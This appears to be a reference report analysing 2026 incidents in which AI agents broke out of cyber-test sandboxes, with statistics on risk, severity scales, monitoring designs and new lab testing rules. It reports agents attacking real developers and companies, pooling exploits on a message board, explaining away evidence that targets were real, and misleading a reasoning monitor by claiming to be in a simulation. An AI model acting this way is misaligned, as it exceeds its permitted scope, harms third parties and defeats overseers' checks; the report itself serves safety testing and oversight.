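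The AISI transcripts show the same difficulty. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet the agent seems to have treated the developers who used GitHub as part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other AI developers.

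They recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated. This is sensible, although in a recreated test the model is right that its surroundings are simulated. When classifying a failure, a lab should give more weight to the evidence the model had and what it did next than to what it said it believed. The table applies this to the cases where nobody told the model to escape.

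| Case | Working barrier? | How the model got through | Did it show that it knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July intrusion | Yes | Agents exploited a weakness | Yes, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment |
| Irregular, Opus 4.7 | No | Testers left the internet open by mistake | It knew the company was real but assumed it had permission |
| Irregular, Mythos 5 | No | Same mistake | It considered the possibility, then explained the evidence away |
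| Irregular, research model | No | Same mistake | Only late in the run, and then it stopped |
| Irregular, early Opus 4.6 | No | Same mistake | It briefly considered that the machines might be unrelated |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | None facing the internet | Testers opened the internet on purpose | It recognised that GitHub was real but not that its users were outsiders |

### Bad sandbox or misaligned model?

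Some security specialists put most of the blame on the people who built the tests. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had run its agents without restricting their network access. Because the cyber filters were also off, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". In July, Anthropic similarly described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

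Others put more emphasis on the model. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the conduct "genie behavior", a name that suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted. By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its diagnosis to a failure of operational security and two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also treats alignment as an additional aspect of the incident, but says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

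Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that a few commentators suspected a publicity stunt. This is hard to believe of AISI, a government body with no model to sell. GitHub also confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service.

Willison is right that a closed network would have prevented the attacks, and Anthropic says the same about its own incidents. But an open network explains only why an attack was possible. A full explanation also has to account for why agents stayed within their limits in 112 of AISI's 122 runs but not in the other 10.

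Anthropic had developed training exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task, but it did not use them to train the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, though it has not found a single root cause. The admission carries some weight because blaming only operational failures would have made the model look better.

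### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by July 24. The next day, AISI began the runs in which Mythos 5 attacked third parties. According to Anthropic's July account, it notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on July 27. The account does not mention a warning to AISI.

If the only problem was a misconfigured network at Irregular, there was little reason to warn anyone else. AISI had opened its network on purpose, so an accidental opening elsewhere would have seemed barely relevant. But if Mythos 5 would also attack real systems to finish an exercise, every tester about to give it an open connection needed to know. On July 30 Anthropic was still describing the incidents as mainly operational.

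Repairing a network setting does not change how the model tends to behave. In the next sandbox, it may find a different opening, or one that its testers consider acceptable. A lab that blames only the model may make the opposite error, retraining the model but leaving the faulty environment in place for a more capable successor. Where unclear instructions caused much of the trouble, as with Opus 4.7, better prompts are an easy fix, but they protect outsiders only if the model follows them.

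### A severity scale

The following scale is this reference's own synthesis, not a lab's or institute's. It ranks failures by how much concern they should raise about the next test, so it counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code was not part of AISI's containment, so that refusal should not lower the rating.

| Level | What the model did | Example |
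|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used a fault in the sandbox without compromising anything outside it | Misconfigurations that Anthropic found when it reviewed its internal tests |
| 2 | Crossed a limit outside the sandbox through an opening the testers had left, without acting against outsiders | OpenAI's agents leaving notes for one another through a shared login in May |
| 3 | Defeated a working barrier without acting against outsiders, or acted against outsiders without clearly recognising them as such | OpenAI's agents taking control of the package service in June; the early Opus 4.6 at Irregular |
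| 4 | Kept acting against outsiders despite clear evidence that they were real | Opus 4.7 at Irregular; Mythos 5 at Irregular and AISI |
| 5 | Defeated a working barrier and then knowingly acted against outsiders | OpenAI's July intrusion |

The research model that stopped belongs at level 3, since it attacked a real company before recognising that the company was real. If it had then continued, as it did in most replays, it would have reached level 4. When testers ask a model to escape, the scale covers only actions that go beyond their instructions.

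A lab should record the damage separately from its rating of the model's conduct. Mythos 5 has the same rating for its conduct at Irregular and at AISI, although it entered a company's database in one case and was turned away in the other. The company whose database was compromised needs a prompt and detailed warning whatever the rating.

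## Estimating the risk of the next test after a failure

A lab that has had a containment failure should raise its estimate of the risk of another in its next test. The size of the increase depends on how many runs the lab plans, how many it has completed safely, and whether one agent breaking containment makes it easier for others to do so. Here, a run is one agent's attempt at one task, and a failure is a containment failure, not an unsolved task.

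### Small risks in large tests

Suppose every run has the same probability p of a containment failure and the runs are independent. A single run stays contained with probability 1 − p, and N runs all stay contained with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.001, that chance is about 63% over 1,000 runs and above 99.99% over 10,000 runs.

A lab can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs at 1%, it needs p, the chance of failure in each run, to be about one in a million. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents when it resumed its cyber tests in July, so even a negligible risk per agent could have made a failure somewhere in the test almost certain.

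### Learning from past runs

Nobody knows p in advance, so a lab has to estimate it from experience. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied a similar problem with software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The reactor's operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies, and could test it on realistic simulated emergencies. Littlewood and Wright asked how much more testing the software should undergo if it failed once and engineers then fixed the fault.

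Their Bayesian method starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p is before any testing, and revises it as results come in. A uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. With that prior, the probability that p is above 0.001 after n runs without a failure is 0.999^(n + 1), which falls below 1% at 4,602 runs. If one run has failed, getting below 1% takes 6,635 runs in total.

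That total is the same whenever the failure happens, so a later failure leaves less testing to do. A failure on the 1,000th run leaves 5,635 more runs, while a failure on the 4,602nd leaves only 2,033. Littlewood and Wright consider this too lenient, because a system that fails late then has to pass a shorter test than the one it just failed.

Littlewood and Wright also point out that 99% confidence in a low p does not forecast the chance of failure in a planned set of runs. After n clean runs, the chance of at least one failure in the next m runs is m / (n + m + 1). A lab that has completed 4,602 clean runs and plans another 1,000 would still face a 17.8% chance of a failure. They therefore prefer to set the target as a forecast, which greatly increases the number of clean runs needed after each failure.

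| Failures so far | Total runs for 99% confidence that p is below 0.001 | Total runs to bring the risk over the next 1,000 down to 17.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 14,766 |

Under the forecast rule, a system always has to pass a longer test than the one it failed. The rule also suits a lab better, because the lab wants to know what will happen in the test it has scheduled.

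A uniform prior suits someone who knows nothing about the system. Labs usually start out fairly confident in their sandboxes, and a single failure can greatly reduce that confidence. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 90% chance that its sandbox is sound, failing on average once in 100,000 runs, and a 10% chance that it is weak, failing once in 1,000. The lab then sees one failure in 1,000 runs. A weak sandbox would produce exactly one failure about 37% of the time, and a sound one about 1% of the time. The probability that the sandbox is weak therefore rises from 10% to about 81%, and the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 runs rises from 7% to 51%.

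A failure is also evidence about related systems. Littlewood and Wright note that a failure may reflect poor working practices or a problem that is harder than it looked. All four incidents that Anthropic disclosed happened in environments built by the same outside company, so finding one was a reason to worry about the company's other environments before anyone had searched their records.

### How much credit a repair deserves

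The regulator in the reactor case wanted to treat repaired software as new and give it the same test again. This leaves out the evidence from the earlier failure, even though it sounds strict. If the count restarts after every failure, even a system that nobody has repaired will eventually complete 4,603 runs in a row without failing, by luck.

Littlewood and Wright assume that software is as unreliable after a repair as it was before, because nobody knows how much of the total risk came from the fault that engineers removed. The limited evidence they had suggested that the risk from individual faults varies by several orders of magnitude, and that some faults contribute very little. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. They acknowledge that their model leaves out this possibility, so even assuming no improvement may be too optimistic.

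A lab testing agents has another reason for caution, because an agent that finds one route closed may look for another. A fault in reactor software, by contrast, does nothing until a particular emergency triggers it. Suppose one route accounts for 80% of failures. Closing it cuts the risk by 80% if the agents that would have used it give up, but by only 40% if half of them find another way out. After OpenAI's July repairs, agents regained internet access about three hours into the new runs.

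Still, a repair that a lab can check directly deserves some credit. Testers who left a network connection open by mistake can close it and confirm that nothing gets through. They don't need thousands of clean runs to know that this particular cause is gone. A patch to a complicated service deserves much less credit, since testers can usually confirm only that the old attack no longer works.

Anthropic measured the effect of clearer instructions by replaying its incidents from points shortly before the harm. In unedited replays, Claude Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company's site about 69% of the time. When Anthropic added a notice to the site saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and almost all of the remaining actions were reading rather than attacking. The rate fell to zero only with an explicit ban from the operator.

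Claude Mythos 5 was harder to restrain. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. A lab should therefore not assume that a rule in its opening instructions will work as well hours later.

### One discovery, hundreds of failures

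The calculations so far assume that runs are independent. If 1,000 independent runs each have a 0.001 probability of failing and at least one fails, the average number of failures is only 1.6. By contrast, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July.

According to METR, about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part early on July 11. Then one agent confirmed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced the method and posted it, and participation rose to over 90%. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N roughly estimates the probability of the initial discovery, but a lab also has to estimate how many other agents will use the method.

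Sharing can also make individual agents more dangerous. METR found that some agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own attempts but would give the others useful information. A lab that tested its agents one at a time would not have seen this behaviour, so its estimate of p would have been too low.

Correlation between runs makes a clean record less informative too. If 4,600 agents use the same service in the same week and none finds its flaw, the lab learns much less than it would from 4,600 independent trials. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the size of each batch and r is the correlation within it. If each batch has 1,000 runs and r is 0.01, then 4,600 runs provide about as much information as 420 independent ones. A lab would have trouble measuring r, but it should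 not assume r is zero.

The same uncertainty applies to the Anthropic research model that ended its own attack. In Anthropic's replays, which lasted at most ten actions each, the model stopped again only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, a model that continues once might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

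### Barriers that fail together

Labs use several barriers so that one can hold when another fails. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time and fail independently, both fail in 0.01% of cases. But if a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats both, that cause alone makes both fail in 0.1% of cases. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each barrier, coincide in about 0.008% of cases if they are independent. Both barriers then fail in about 0.11% of cases, roughly eleven times as often as if all their failures were independent.

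Engineers call this common-cause failure and often write the shared fraction as β. If each barrier fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is about βq + ((1 − β)q)². In the example, nearly all of the risk comes from βq. Adding a third barrier with the same weakness reduces the total only from 0.108% to 0.100%, while halving the shared fraction reduces it to about 0.06%.

The package service was a common cause of containment failures at OpenAI, because agents used it both to reach the internet and to contact one another. OpenAI now says each security objective needs several independent controls, and that labs should expect models to attack those controls.

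Two barriers that look different can share a weakness. For example, one bad argument can defeat both a model's own restraint and a monitor that reads its reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of Mythos 5's attack, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it was misled by the model's claims that it was in a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

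However, hiding the reasoning is not a general solution. In the research model's case, the same monitor probably caught the attack only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. To find common causes of failure, a lab has to check each pair of barriers for a single event that would defeat both, such as a stolen administrator login or a wrong network setting.

### Impossible tasks and long runs

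Some runs are much riskier than others, and OpenAI's data gives an idea of which ones. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved.

An average can hide this difference. Suppose p is 0.001 across the whole benchmark and the risk is distributed the same way as the discussion. Then p is about 0.004 for the unsolved tasks and 0.00009 for the others. A thousand runs on unsolved tasks would have a 98% to 99% chance of at least one failure, compared with about 9% for the same number of runs on the others. Discussion is only a rough substitute for risk, since an agent can ask for help without attacking anyone. But the gap is large enough that a lab should estimate the two groups separately.

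An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets, or around 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit with the assigned flaw. That is well over the 198 unsolved tasks. The gap may exist because OpenAI's version did not check which flaw an agent had used, so some tasks that were impossible by the assigned route could still be solved by another.

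Longer runs were riskier too. OpenAI gave agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than its public products allow, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. The published results do not fully separate this from the effect of difficult tasks, because an agent with an impossible task is also likely to use more of its budget.

A lab should not count a ten-minute run and a three-day run as equal. In the version of Littlewood and Wright's rule for systems that run continuously, it takes about 4,605 hours without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one per 1,000 hours, or 6,638 hours if there has been one failure. A lab could count agent-hours in the same way. But the calculation assumes a constant rate, and OpenAI found that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they went on, so ten runs of 100 hours are probably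 riskier than 1,000 runs of one hour.

### Anthropic's search and simulations

A lab can estimate p from past runs only if it finds its past failures. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident because the AI agent doing the search overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while gathering records for METR.

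The wider search that followed covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged.

Missed failures make a clean record look better than it is. If a search finds only half of all failures, a lab needs about 9,200 runs with no detected failures, instead of 4,600, to reach the same confidence.

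The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. The three incidents from the first search involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 runs. All four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. Neither rate is much use for planning a hacking test, because both include many runs in which the agent had little reason to look for outside targets. A planner needs the rate for agents that have an open connection and can't finish their task. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, which had an open connection by design, 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions.

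Anthropic also reports a much higher rate, 82%, but it comes from a simulated version of the incidents, not from rerunning the misconfigured tests. Anthropic built a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and an automated auditor tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

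With 150 runs, chance alone could put the 82% off by about six percentage points. The setup is a larger source of uncertainty. Anthropic says the auditor probably pushed the rates up, and the models took severely harmful actions only when they thought, correctly, that at least part of their surroundings was fake.

The 82% also applies only once an agent is in this kind of situation. Suppose one run in 1,000 of a real test reaches it. Mythos 5 would then have a p of about 0.0008, and the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs would be 56%. Switching to Mythos 5.1 would reduce that chance to 28%, while keeping Mythos 5 and making the situation ten times rarer would reduce it to 8%. On these figures, changing the test to make the situation rarer reduces the risk more than switching models.

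How often a model misbehaves in one simulation is weak evidence of how often it will in another. Anthropic also gave its models tasks outside cybersecurity that they could not complete without probing or breaking a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, although it had taken severely harmful actions in only 27% of runs in the hacking exercise.

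In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of the production models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated company. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Even a model with no failures in 150 runs could have a true failure rate of nearly 2%, and at that rate a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly produce failures.

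### Whether the test is worth the risk

A lab should run a test if V > P × H + C, where V is the value of the information the test will provide, P is the chance of a containment failure over the whole test, H is the average harm if one happens, and C is the cost of running the test.

Test results are valuable because they can change what the lab does. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model with light safeguards would cause $100 million of harm. Strict safeguards would prevent that harm but cost $10 million whether or not the model is dangerous. Without a test, the lab should choose strict safeguards, because light ones have an expected cost of $20 million.

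A perfect test would let the lab use strict safeguards only when it needed them, at an expected cost of $2 million, so the test is worth $8 million. If the test misses a quarter of dangerous models, the lab will sometimes release one with light safeguards, and the test is worth only $3.5 million. If the lab would use strict safeguards whatever the result, the test is worth nothing for this decision.

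Suppose the test costs $1 million and a containment failure would cause $50 million of harm on average. If the chance of a failure is 5%, the test's cost plus the expected harm is $3.5 million. The perfect test is clearly worth running, and the flawed one breaks even. If a recent failure raises the chance to 10%, the total becomes $6 million. The perfect test is still worth running, but the flawed one is not.

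A known failure can also reduce V. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym would have accepted the flags that agents generated for themselves in July, so a high score might have shown only that the agents could cheat. A lab that restarts such a test without fixing the scoring takes a bigger risk and gets a less reliable result.

H has to include the full harm to outsiders, even if the lab will never pay for it. Otherwise the lab will run too many tests, because it gets much of the benefit while other people bear much of the risk. One objection is that a lab has no right to weigh its own gains against the losses of people who never agreed to take part. This objection is serious if V includes the benefit of a faster product launch, but weaker if the benefit is protecting the public from a dangerous release.

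The lab should also compare the full test with smaller versions. Leaving out ExploitGym's unsolved tasks might remove much of the risk and would keep 700 of the 898 tasks. But earlier models could already solve those 700, so the lab might miss a jump in ability.

### When the numbers are too weak to decide

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that there is scientific justification for claiming only "relatively modest" levels of software reliability. The reactor's target of one failure in 1,000 was also modest, and it was acceptable because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup that did not depend on software. The licensing process relied on qualitative arguments, and the operator volunteered the statistical test as additional evidence.

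AI labs are in a weaker position. To show with 99% confidence that p is below one in a million, a lab would need about 4.6 million clean runs, each carrying the risk it was trying to measure. The runs would also have to resemble the planned test, but the point of the test is often to try a new model. H is even harder to estimate, because there have been only a few serious incidents and the next could do far more harm.

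A lab can still use rough numbers to reject a test, though not to show that a very large test is safe. If even an optimistic estimate of p implies a high chance of serious harm, the test should not go ahead as planned.

If P is uncertain, the lab can calculate its break-even value, (V − C) / H, which in the example above is 14% for the perfect test and 5% for the flawed one. The lab can then make an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of P. If both are below the break-even value, it can run the test without agreeing on an exact figure, and if both are above, it should not run the test. If the break-even value lies between the two estimates, further calculation with the same data won't help, and the lab should change the test or wait for better evidence.

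A small pilot can provide some of that evidence. A pilot of 50 runs has about a 98% chance of including at least one failure if 8% of runs fail, but only about a 5% chance if one run in 1,000 fails. A pilot is also bad at revealing problems that depend on the number of agents, since 50 agents might never notice one another on a service where thousands would.

Changing the test can reduce the harm even when nobody can estimate P. If agents have no way to communicate, one agent's discovery can't spread to hundreds of others, whether the chance of that discovery is 1% or 10%.

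## Stricter controls and what they do to the measurement

Making a test safer can also change what it measures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities among the shared features of labs' policies. A new control can cause a lab to underestimate a model if it lowers the model's score and nobody notices.

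A control does not affect the score if the agent can still do everything to its assigned target that it could have done without the control. Cutting the sandbox off from the internet meets this condition when the agent needs nothing from outside, but a filter that blocks hacking does not. Whether most other controls meet it depends on how testers set them up.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Effect on the capability score |
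|---|---|---|---|
| Full network isolation | Agents reaching outsiders through an open connection | Preparing tools in advance | None if the agent has the tools it needs; otherwise too low |
| No shared services | Escapes through a common service; agents passing on discoveries | Rebuilding how test machines get software | None for agents working alone; hides what a group could do |
| No impossible tasks | Stuck agents looking for other targets | Checking every task | Same number solved, higher percentage |
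| Smaller batches | One discovery spreading to many agents | Time | None if the total number of runs stays the same |
| Time limits | Agents turning to out-of-scope methods late in a run | Lost results from long runs | Too low if agents were still making progress |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | Failures visible in reasoning, actions or network traffic | Computing power and on-call staff | Usually small, but stopped runs have no result |
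| Production instructions and agent software | The model's tendency to leave its task | Little | Unknown |
| Production filters | Hacking of any kind | Little | Far too low |

### The hundredfold reduction

After the July intrusion, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's public products, compared with the shorter, more generic prompts it uses to test research models. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent, giving it tools and managing what it remembers. A system prompt is the standing instructions the model receives.

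If the effect is real, it is very large. If each run had a one in 1,000 chance of failure, a 100-fold reduction would cut the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent runs from near certainty to about 10%.

But the evidence is limited. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe its best result rather than a typical one. It has not published the number of runs or the starting rate. Its technical report credits the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another.

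OpenAI also has not said how many ExploitGym tasks the models solved in the production setup, which matters most for the measurement. The score would still be valid if a model attacked its assigned target as hard as before and left everything else alone. But the same instructions might make the model more cautious about hacking in general, so that it gives up early on tasks it could have solved. The test would then be safer, but the score would be too low. A lab could check which has happened by running a small set of solvable tasks in strict isolation, with and without the production setup, and comparing the results.

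Production filters block the activity that a hacking test measures, and GPT-5.5 made no progress on ExploitGym with them on. OpenAI also has an "auto-review" system for Codex, in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they take effect. OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested. A lab could probably leave this kind of check on during a capability test, provided the reviewing model could identify the targets in scope and let the agent attack them.

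*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to OpenAI's description of such measures as "reducing misalignment" and argues that they treat the symptoms. The objection is sound, because the production prompt doesn't change the underlying model. Even if a model does well in the production setup, labs therefore still need to test it without safeguards, under strong containment.

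Some instructions should be safe to keep in both kinds of test. Anthropic now asks testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope and where the network boundaries are. It wants boundaries phrased as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A claim can prove false, as it did in the tests that Irregular built, and the model may then doubt whether anything it sees is real. An order still applies if the network is open by mistake. Such an order should have little effect on the measurement, since an attack on someone else's server was never supposed to count.

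### Isolation and shared services

Full isolation would have prevented the incidents at Irregular and AISI. Anthropic now wants cyber tests to run offline by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, the login keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, and testers verify the setup before every evaluation. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Checking the setup before each test takes little time compared with the months that the fault at Irregular went unnoticed.

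Isolation does not change the model or its instructions, but it lowers the score when it takes away something the agent would have used. OpenAI explains that AISI had opened its network partly so that agents could download tools. To run the same test offline, testers would have to guess which tools an attacker would want and install them beforehand. The worse their guesses, the more the score would understate what the model can do.

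How much this matters depends on the task. An ExploitGym agent already has the program's source code and an input that triggers the flaw, so an offline sandbox with a good set of tools should come close to real conditions. It is harder to equip a sandbox for an exercise that simulates an attack on a whole company. Testers can at least record which missing tools the agents request, install the reasonable ones and rerun the affected tasks.

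OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access in July, but its agents got out through a shared service. So a lab that blocks direct access also has to examine everything else the sandbox can reach. OpenAI has removed the package service from its research containers. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which separate the code from the underlying computer, and behind two independent sets of network barriers, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Anthropic began retiring shared internal services in April, before any of the incidents became public.

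OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says these changes came with "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, a significant number of workloads for Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, had yet to be moved to the new environments. A smaller testing organisation might spend less by giving each run its own copy of the software it needs and deleting the copy afterwards.

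Removing shared services also stops agents from helping one another, which affects what a lab can learn. OpenAI says that by pooling work, the July agents amplified their capabilities well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone. A criminal could deliberately set up such a group, and tests of isolated agents will not measure that threat. A lab that wants to measure it should run a separate test with a communication channel that the lab provides and can read. An accidental message board is a poor substitute because nobody knows which agents used it or how much it contributed to their scores.

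### Tasks, batches and time limits

Agents are more likely to leave their task when they cannot complete it, so Anthropic asks testers to confirm beforehand that every challenge is solvable in principle. For a hard challenge, the only convincing confirmation may be a working solution, which can take a specialist days to write.

Removing an impossible task loses no information about what a model can do, but it raises the percentage of tasks solved. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17% of the full ExploitGym set. If testers found and removed 300 impossible tasks, the same 157 would be 26%. Labs should therefore compare the number of tasks solved, or recalculate old scores on the reduced set. This reasoning applies only to tasks that testers know to be impossible, not to those that no model has solved yet.

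Testers will not identify every impossible task, so agents also need a working way to stop, which the early Opus 4.6 lacked at Irregular. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop safely by rewarding them when they do. This training could lead agents to give up too soon in a capability test, as Opus 4.7 often did on ExploitGym. Testers can check for this by giving the same model some of the tasks it abandoned and telling it that a solution exists.

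Smaller batches limit how many agents can act on a discovery before someone notices. They don't change the score if the lab eventually completes the same number of runs, but if it stops after the first batch, the result is much less precise. If the true success rate is 20%, an estimate from 50 runs will typically be within about 11 percentage points of it, and an estimate from 1,000 runs within about 2.5.

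Time limits distort the result more. Agents with very large reasoning budgets drove most of the July incident. OpenAI had given them those budgets to measure their maximum ability. A strict limit would have reduced the risk but hidden whatever the models could do only with more time.

A time limit also has to be quite short to prevent escapes. In another case, OpenAI describes a model that took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up. A limit of under an hour would have stopped that model, but it would also cut short ordinary ExploitGym attempts, which can last two hours.

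A better approach is to record the score at several time limits. If the number of solved tasks stops rising after two hours, a two-day run is unlikely to add much. If it is still rising, the lab can give a few tasks more time under close supervision. The lab should also consider what decision the score will inform. Runs longer than any customer can buy are irrelevant to ordinary use of the product, but they matter if someone steals the model and can run it for as long as they like.

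### Monitoring that can stop a run

Monitoring can catch failures that the testers did not foresee, provided the failures leave a trace in the agent's reasoning, actions or network traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI have built different monitoring systems.

Anthropic uses a classifier that detects aggressive probing of the test environment, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it flags one of these, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

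OpenAI's system has up to four stages, each slower and more expensive than the one before. The first looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity and accepts many false alarms. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it flags a problem, an investigating agent reconstructs the whole run, and for sensitive work a further automated stage compares the record with network logs before alerting anyone. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, training runs of the most advanced models start with the reviewing model instead of the first stage. It checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

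OpenAI's response may be too slow for some failures. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. Once someone gives the order, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. But on July 11, OpenAI's agents posted live credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first reading data on a Hugging Face server. Anthropic's automatic block has an advantage in such cases, although it will also end more harmless runs by mistake.

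OpenAI's post of August 18 puts the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", a figure the press has widely reported. Inference compute is the computing used to run a model rather than train it. A test that uses 1,000 hours of a chip's time would therefore need about 200 more for the monitors, which is a modest addition for a single high-risk test. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company has not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitors, so nobody outside can work out the total overhead. The estimate also leaves out the wages of the people on call.

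A monitor that only watches should not affect the score unless the agent changes its behaviour because it expects to be watched. A monitor that stops runs leaves gaps in the data. Suppose a lab makes 100 attempts, the monitor stops 10 of them, and 32 of the other 90 succeed. The success rate is 32% if the lab counts the stopped runs as failures, 36% if it leaves them out, and 42% if all 10 would have succeeded. The lab can't assume that the stopped runs were typical, because the most skilful hacking may also look the most suspicious. It should publish the range and plan its safeguards around the 42% figure, unless a review of the stopped runs shows that the agents had already abandoned their assigned targets.

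### Would monitoring have caught the July intrusion?

OpenAI claimed in August that the reasoning monitors it had since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October it replayed the recorded activity through an expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach.

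Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the company has published no independent validation of the replay. It had also used findings from the investigation to improve the monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, and it is much easier to catch an incident after studying it than to catch a new one. Replaying a known attack also does not measure how often the monitor raises false alarms, and frequent false alarms will soon make a monitor less effective.

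Agents first got back online just after midnight on July 8, about 76 hours before they first read data from a Hugging Face server. An alert some 30 hours before that breach would have come long after they got online. OpenAI may be counting from the night of July 9, when an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and then reached the internet. If so, other agents had unauthorised access for nearly two days before the alert.

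Even so, the basic claim is believable, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught them. It is less certain that paging staff earlier would have stopped the attack, since OpenAI's staff did not stop that run after the June 27 alert.

A case from September is better evidence because the monitors were working on a live run. Business Today reports that a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error and that the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is still OpenAI's own account, and the monitor did not prevent the containment failure. But staff learned of it during the run, and OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models.

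### The new rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its test rules on August 31. They apply to every outside organisation that runs cyber tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. Besides using the offline sandbox, the solvability check and the explicit scope, testers must continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. The monitor must be given the scope of the exercise, and must alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond it.

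Anthropic reviews each test that needs the internet individually, working with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. The exception is sensible because an absolute ban would make some realistic tests impossible. But it makes the monitor the main barrier between the agent and the public, and Anthropic's own monitors have sometimes treated a model's claim that its surroundings were simulated as true.

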